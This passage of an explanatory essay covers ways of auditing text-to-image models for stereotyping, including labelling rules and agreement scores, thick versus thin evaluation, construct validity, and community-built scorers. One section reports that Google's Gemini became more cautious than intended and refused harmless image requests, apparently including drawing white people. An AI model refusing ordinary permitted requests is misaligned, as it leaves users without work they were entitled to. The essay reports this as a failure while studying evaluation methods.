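| Does the person act? | What the person is doing, or "nothing" | Most people, with clear rules |
| Who is in charge? | Who leads, helps or receives help when there are two people | Most people, though some scenes are ambiguous |
| Does the person look sad or heroic? | Expression, posture, costume, glowing body parts | Trained labellers |
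| Is the equipment usable? | Missing or impossible parts, and whether the person is using it correctly | People who use that equipment |

The last column is partly a judgement, because Mack and colleagues measured agreement only for their four broad groups. After three rounds of refining the rules, two researchers reached a kappa of 0.75 for pity, 0.74 for extremes, 0.79 for equipment and 0.37 for illness and death. Other labellers probably couldn't do much better, since these two had written the rules together. On a different task, comparing moods, three untrained raters in the study by Tian and colleagues reached only 0.27.

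The kappa of 0.37 makes agreement look worse than it was. The researchers agreed on 90% of images, but few images showed illness or death, and even a few disagreements lower kappa sharply when a feature is rare. Suppose two labellers each flag five of 60 images and have only two in common. They agree on 54 of the 60, or 90%, yet kappa is about 0.35. The low figure still matters, because each labeller in this example missed three of the five images the other flagged. The illness and death group also combined hospital beds with vaguer signs of the afterlife, such as clouds and an aura. Counting the beds separately would probably raise agreement.

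Whether an image focuses on the person should be the easiest thing to count. According to Thieme and colleagues, participants in Mack's focus groups called it "dehumanizing" when the equipment was more prominent than the person. Checking whether the face is visible would be a better test of this than comparing sizes, because a wheelchair is much larger than a face in any ordinary photograph.

It also seems easy to record whether the person in an image is doing anything, but nobody has tested this. Idleness is one of the twelve types, yet the detailed labelling rules include no criterion for it. As with sadness, an auditor would also need images of "a person" from the same model for comparison, and neither prompt should specify an activity.

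Equipment is the hardest thing to check, despite having the highest kappa. The labelling rules allowed the researchers to look up any device they didn't recognise, but ordinary participants struggled, and one wasn't sure whether the object on a deaf person's head was a real hearing device. A wheelchair user could check a sample of wheelchair images quickly, but would not necessarily know whether a hearing aid was right. Automated checks are not yet a good substitute. GPT-4o mini missed equipment problems in 11 of the 50 images, and Thieme and colleagues cite research in which automatic scores often penalised accurate equipment and rewarded errors such as a braille display drawn as paper.

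Several of these measures also depend on the prompt. A hospital bed is a stereotype in response to "a person with epilepsy" but not "a person with epilepsy in hospital", so Mack and colleagues' rules require labellers to know what the user asked for. But seeing the word "epilepsy" in the prompt could influence what labellers see in the image. An auditor can avoid this by having labellers who haven't seen the prompt record the bed, then checking whether the prompt asked for a medical setting.

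## What counting cannot establish

Labellers can reliably record a hospital bed, but it is less clear that they can record everything participants object to in an image. In the 2025 paper that followed the South Asian focus groups, Qadri and colleagues argue that they can't. The argument has three premises:

1. How well an image represents people depends on what it means, as well as what it shows.
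2. What it means depends on who is looking and in what context.
3. Counts and similarity scores record only what is visible.

If all three are true, counts alone can't measure representation.

The paper borrows its terms from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the example of a wink. A thin description of a wink is that someone closed one eye. A thick description explains what the wink was for, which might be to signal to a conspirator, to flirt or to make fun of someone else's wink. The movement could look the same in each case. A thin evaluation likewise records what is in an image, while a thick evaluation also covers what the image means to the people it depicts.

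The first two premises are standard in media studies and hard to dispute. The third is too strong, because a labeller can also record an interpretation, such as "this person looks pitied", and an auditor can count those labels. The difficulty is who interprets the images and who chose the categories. Qadri and colleagues also make this criticism, since many audits use narrow scales and annotators who don't know the culture.

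Counting may still miss some judgements. Several participants could say only that a wrong-looking image had a "vibe". People can give such an image a low rating, but a developer couldn't work out from the rating what to fix.

### Five ways to judge an image

The evidence comes from workshops with 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Participants first wrote prompts that combined an identity with a local place or event, then commented on the resulting images alone. The researchers deliberately didn't define a "good" representation. In four-hour workshops, participants then discussed the images and tried to improve them. Qadri and colleagues sorted their judgements into five dimensions:

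| Dimension | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real object look right? | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower had the wrong form |
| Missingness | Is something expected absent? | Images of Sri Lanka had no beaches or railway stations |
| Specificity | Does the image show this group, or a similar one? | Women in Pakistan wore long dresses that looked Arab |
| Coherence | Do the parts belong together? | A Sinhalese new year scene had Tamil clothes and Chinese-looking lanterns |
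| Connotation | What does the image imply? | Every Pakistani man had a beard, as in Western stereotypes |

Qadri and colleagues think that thin methods suit the first dimension and thick methods suit dimensions such as coherence and connotation, but they leave testing this to future work. The examples don't fit this division neatly, because an auditor can count beaches and the complaint about beards is about frequency. The man who made it pointed out that another participant had no beard and that his own was short.

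Coherence is harder to count because each part of a picture may be correct on its own. One participant objected to women being shown wearing jewellery at a press club, where women go to protest. Another objected to people being shown boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. An auditor could write a rule against either, but only after someone had pointed out the problem.

Participants also disagreed about what they wanted. One Pakistani participant said that ambassadors would want a whitewashed picture of the country, while the group wanted stray cats and electricity poles. Another defended images of women in traditional clothes because few Pakistani women dress otherwise in a bazaar. A third replied that one image in four could show a more modern woman. The discussion had therefore produced a reference distribution that an auditor could compare image counts against.

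### Whether a count measures the right thing

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain why a precise number can still mislead. They distinguish a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from the procedure that turns it into a number. For example, socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is one way to measure it.

Confusing a measure with what it is meant to measure can do serious harm. Some US healthcare systems used predicted costs to decide which patients most needed extra care. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, so the systems underestimated the needs of many Black patients.

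A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results, and valid if the results capture the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity. The last column of the table below applies them to one measure of how much a model stereotypes disabled people, the share of images that show a wheelchair.

| Aspect | Question | Wheelchair share |
|---|---|---|
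| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, 98% looks like a stereotype |
| Content | Does it cover the whole construct? | No, it leaves out pity, heroism and who is in charge |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures? | It agrees with CLIP similarity, which has its own problems |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Yes, close-up portraits hide wheelchairs |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes? | Auditors could compare it with disabled viewers' ratings |
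| Hypothesis | Does it support theories about the construct? | Auditors could test whether more varied training photographs lower it |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Developers may remove wheelchairs and change nothing else |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so the count can still be useful despite these weaknesses. It is good evidence that a model overuses wheelchairs, but weaker evidence about stereotyping in general.

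### Two sets with the same counts

Suppose two models each generate ten images of "a person with a disability". Each set shows five women and five men, of whom four use wheelchairs and three are over 65. In the first set, a woman in a wheelchair leads a meeting, a man with a white cane haggles at a market, and a deaf student tells a friend a joke in sign language. In the second set, similar people sit alone by windows or look up gratefully while someone pats them on the shoulder.

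Any score calculated only from wheelchairs, ages and genders must be the same for both sets. Generating 10,000 images from each model wouldn't help, because these labels don't record how the sets differ.

An auditor could add a label for whether the disabled person is doing something, which would separate these two sets. But a set of disabled superheroes would get a perfect score on that label, although disabled participants in Mack's focus groups often disliked heroic portrayals. The label would also count a disabled woman as passive if her husband were handing her tea, which couples do for each other every day.

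The same image can also matter more in one place than in another. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes why a blind community in Kenya wants images of blind students in education and careers. Many people there think educating blind children is unimportant because their job prospects are poor. A picture of a blind girl at a school desk counters that belief. Where everyone expects blind children to go to school, the same picture may seem unremarkable.

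A count can therefore improve while the depiction gets worse. If a model used to put nine of its ten disabled people in wheelchairs, all of them busy, and its replacement produces the pitied set, a developer who tracked only wheelchairs would report the drop from 90% to 40% as progress.

Adding more people from a minority can also backfire. A Kashmiri participant in the workshops said that models seemed to add women in hijabs for diversity. But Muslims are the majority in Kashmir, so adding them there shows more of the dominant group. She also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who weren't Muslim.

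### When added diversity made pictures false

The best-known overcorrection happened in February 2024, when Google let its Gemini app generate images of people. According to Gizmodo (2024), users were outraged by pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google paused the feature within weeks of launch (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

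The Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes for Gemini's image errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, which makes sense for a prompt such as "someone walking a dog", but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range is clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

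An audit that rewarded ethnic variety would have scored many of the false pictures well. But a count with a better reference distribution can detect this problem, as Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They compiled 756 records of who took part in historical events, then prompted DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw the participants. Some prompts also asked for diversity. A classifier labelled the race and gender of each face, and the researchers compared the groups in each image with the historical record:

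excess diversity = (groups in the image − groups in the record) / all possible groups

DALL·E 3's average of 19% across seven racial categories is equivalent to about 1.3 extra racial groups per image, even without a request for diversity. Two diversity requests raised the average to 28% and 31%, or about 2.0 and 2.2 extra groups. Accuracy about which racial groups were present fell from 65% to about 57% and 56%.

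Wan and colleagues report that diversity requests increased the divergence from history by 181.66% on average. That average combines increases of 50% and 63% for race with increases of more than 300% for gender, where the starting figure was very small. One of the gender results for DALL·E 3 is identical to Stable Diffusion's on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The race results are more reliable, although a classifier that misreads one face can add a group that isn't in the picture.

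The researchers reduced the problem by retrieving facts from Wikipedia about who was present and using them to write the image prompt. Accuracy on race rose to about 69%, higher than when the prompt didn't ask for diversity, and the excess fell to about one group per image.

Even this better count records the Viking and the Nazi soldier as the same error, a person of the wrong race. But the two images differ in connotation, and many viewers would find the soldier worse because the picture puts a Black man in the uniform of a regime that persecuted Black people.

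Gemini began generating images of people again in August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* reports technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red teaming and clear product principles. Google didn't allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or any depictions of minors. The announcement gives no details of the evaluation sets, so outsiders can't tell from it how Google tests whether a prompt calls for a range of people.

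### What counting does well

Counting can cover far more models than discussion can. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that bias had decreased over time in general-purpose and photorealistic models, and that models adapted for artistic styles involved a trade-off between style and bias. Hugging Face hosted about 56,000 text-to-image models at the time, so holding one four-hour workshop for each would take about 225,000 hours.

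Counting also reveals patterns that no single image shows and that are easy to miss in three or four, such as how rarely a model draws a disabled man without a wheelchair.

Other people can also check a count. Kolli and colleagues had three annotators independently answer 23 questions about each of 120 sets of ten images. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.89, compared with 0.27 among the raters who compared moods in Tian and colleagues' study. Anyone who doubts a figure for how often wheelchairs appear can generate another 50 images and count again, but checking whether an image is demeaning requires new viewers, who may reasonably disagree with the first ones.

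Auditors can also make a count more reliable by repeating it. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, scores for how far a model leans towards stereotypes correlated at only 0.62 between single runs with different random seeds. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of three runs gives

(3 × 0.62) / (1 + 2 × 0.62) ≈ 0.83

which is the figure the benchmark reports. Repetition improves precision, but it can't fix a measure that leaves out part of the construct.

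### What community judgement costs

Community judgements usually come from small groups, and the members often disagree. Johnson and colleagues worked with ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants disagreed about the appropriateness of 33% of the images they discussed.

The researchers left highly contested criteria out of their scoring rules. For example, participants couldn't agree whether a guide cane with red reflective tape was acceptable, so the rules don't mention tape. This makes the rules easier to apply, but anyone who later uses them won't know about the disagreement.

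Using a model to apply the rules saves time but introduces new errors. A researcher applying the rules for Kerala's racing snake boat approved none of 50 generated images, while GPT-4o approved 17%. The two agreed 83% of the time, but every image GPT-4o approved was wrong by the researcher's standard.

Counting also cannot establish who speaks for a group. In Microsoft's project with three disability organisations, one lead from each organisation did so. The Community Scorers study trained a separate AI model for each lead to predict their ratings of generated images, then tested it on new images. The table shows Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when there is no relationship. LLaVAScore is an existing vision-language model's rating of how well an image matches its prompt.

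| Organisation | CLIPScore | LLaVAScore | Community Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Short stature, Kenya | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Dwarfism, United States | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.50 means the scorer orders 75% of pairs the same way as the lead, compared with 50% for guessing. CLIPScore was barely better than guessing for all three organisations. The Community Scorers' advantage over LLaVAScore could be due to chance.

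The trained scorers were also useful as filters. They let through 20–50% of the images that the leads had rated as poor, while the same AI model without the training let through 95–100%. The trained scorers kept 69–90% of the good images.

These scorers apply one person's judgement, including its inconsistencies, to large numbers of images. When the Kenyan lead for vision impairment rated some images twice, the two sets of ratings agreed with a weighted kappa of only 0.54. Any members who disagree with their lead can influence the scores only through the original consultation.

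### Joining ratings and discussion

In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) tried to combine counting with thick evaluation. Their project involved 59 people from 19 countries. They had planned to build a benchmark from a long list of cultural elements such as food, clothing and festivals. They dropped the plan after holding three online workshops with 34 people, where participants with expertise in cultural studies warned them against a universal test.

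They designed a six-step procedure instead. Evaluators write down their own background, agree on prompts, and record what they expect to see. They then generate at least three images per prompt, rate each one, and discuss the results with others from the same culture. The fixed prompts and rating scales make the results comparable, and the discussion lets evaluators explain them.

To test the procedure, the researchers gave Gemini 13 prompts for each of eight countries and generated three images per prompt, or 312 in total. A member of the team and about two other people from each country rated that country's images. They marked whether each image was stereotyped or demeaning, and scored qualities such as coherence, satisfaction and emotional response on five-point scales.

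Evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and considered about half of those demeaning. The Swiss group marked every image as stereotyped, so a count of stereotypes would have ranked Switzerland's images as the worst possible. But the group considered none of them demeaning, explaining that they matched an idealised view of the country that Switzerland itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. The Ugandan group found 60% of its images demeaning. Gemini had shown rural poverty even for Kampala, the capital, and one evaluator worried that such pictures would put tourists off.

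The ratings and the discussion were most useful together. The Swiss evaluators agreed on coherence less than would be expected by chance. For one picture of a person in Switzerland, two French-speaking evaluators gave 5 and 4, while the only German speaker, who had recognised the clothes as Bavarian lederhosen, gave 1. The average of 3.3 does not show that the lowest rating came from the person who knew most about the clothes.

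The Irish group gave fairly positive emotional ratings to family pictures, many of which included alcohol, but the discussion changed what those ratings seemed to mean. Although the group had laughed at the pictures, they also described them as an accumulation of microaggressions. Irish people living abroad reacted more strongly to the repeated Guinness than those in Ireland.

Agreement within groups was mostly low. Kiden and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Averaged across all ratings, alpha ranged from −0.06 for the Nigerian group to 0.53 for the Pakistani group. The Pakistani and Irish groups agreed most, and both were made up of women of similar ages. The Nigerian group had two men and one woman, who was the only member still living in Nigeria. She found one image demeaning that both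 men accepted. Recruiting similar people would raise agreement but make such differences harder to find.

The study's numbers are less reliable than its explanations. Each country had 39 images and about three evaluators, recruited by convenience sampling. Gemini's images for similar prompts were often suspiciously alike, perhaps because the app reused earlier results, so three images may provide little more information than one.

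Comparisons between countries are especially uncertain because each group rated only its own country's images. The Nigerian group marked 3% of its images as demeaning, while the Ugandan group marked 60%. Gemini may depict Nigerians more respectfully, or the Nigerian evaluators may have been harder to offend. The researchers could partly separate these explanations by mixing real photographs from each country into the set without telling the evaluators which were real. If the Ugandan group also found many of the real photographs demeaning, their stricter standard would account for some of the gap.
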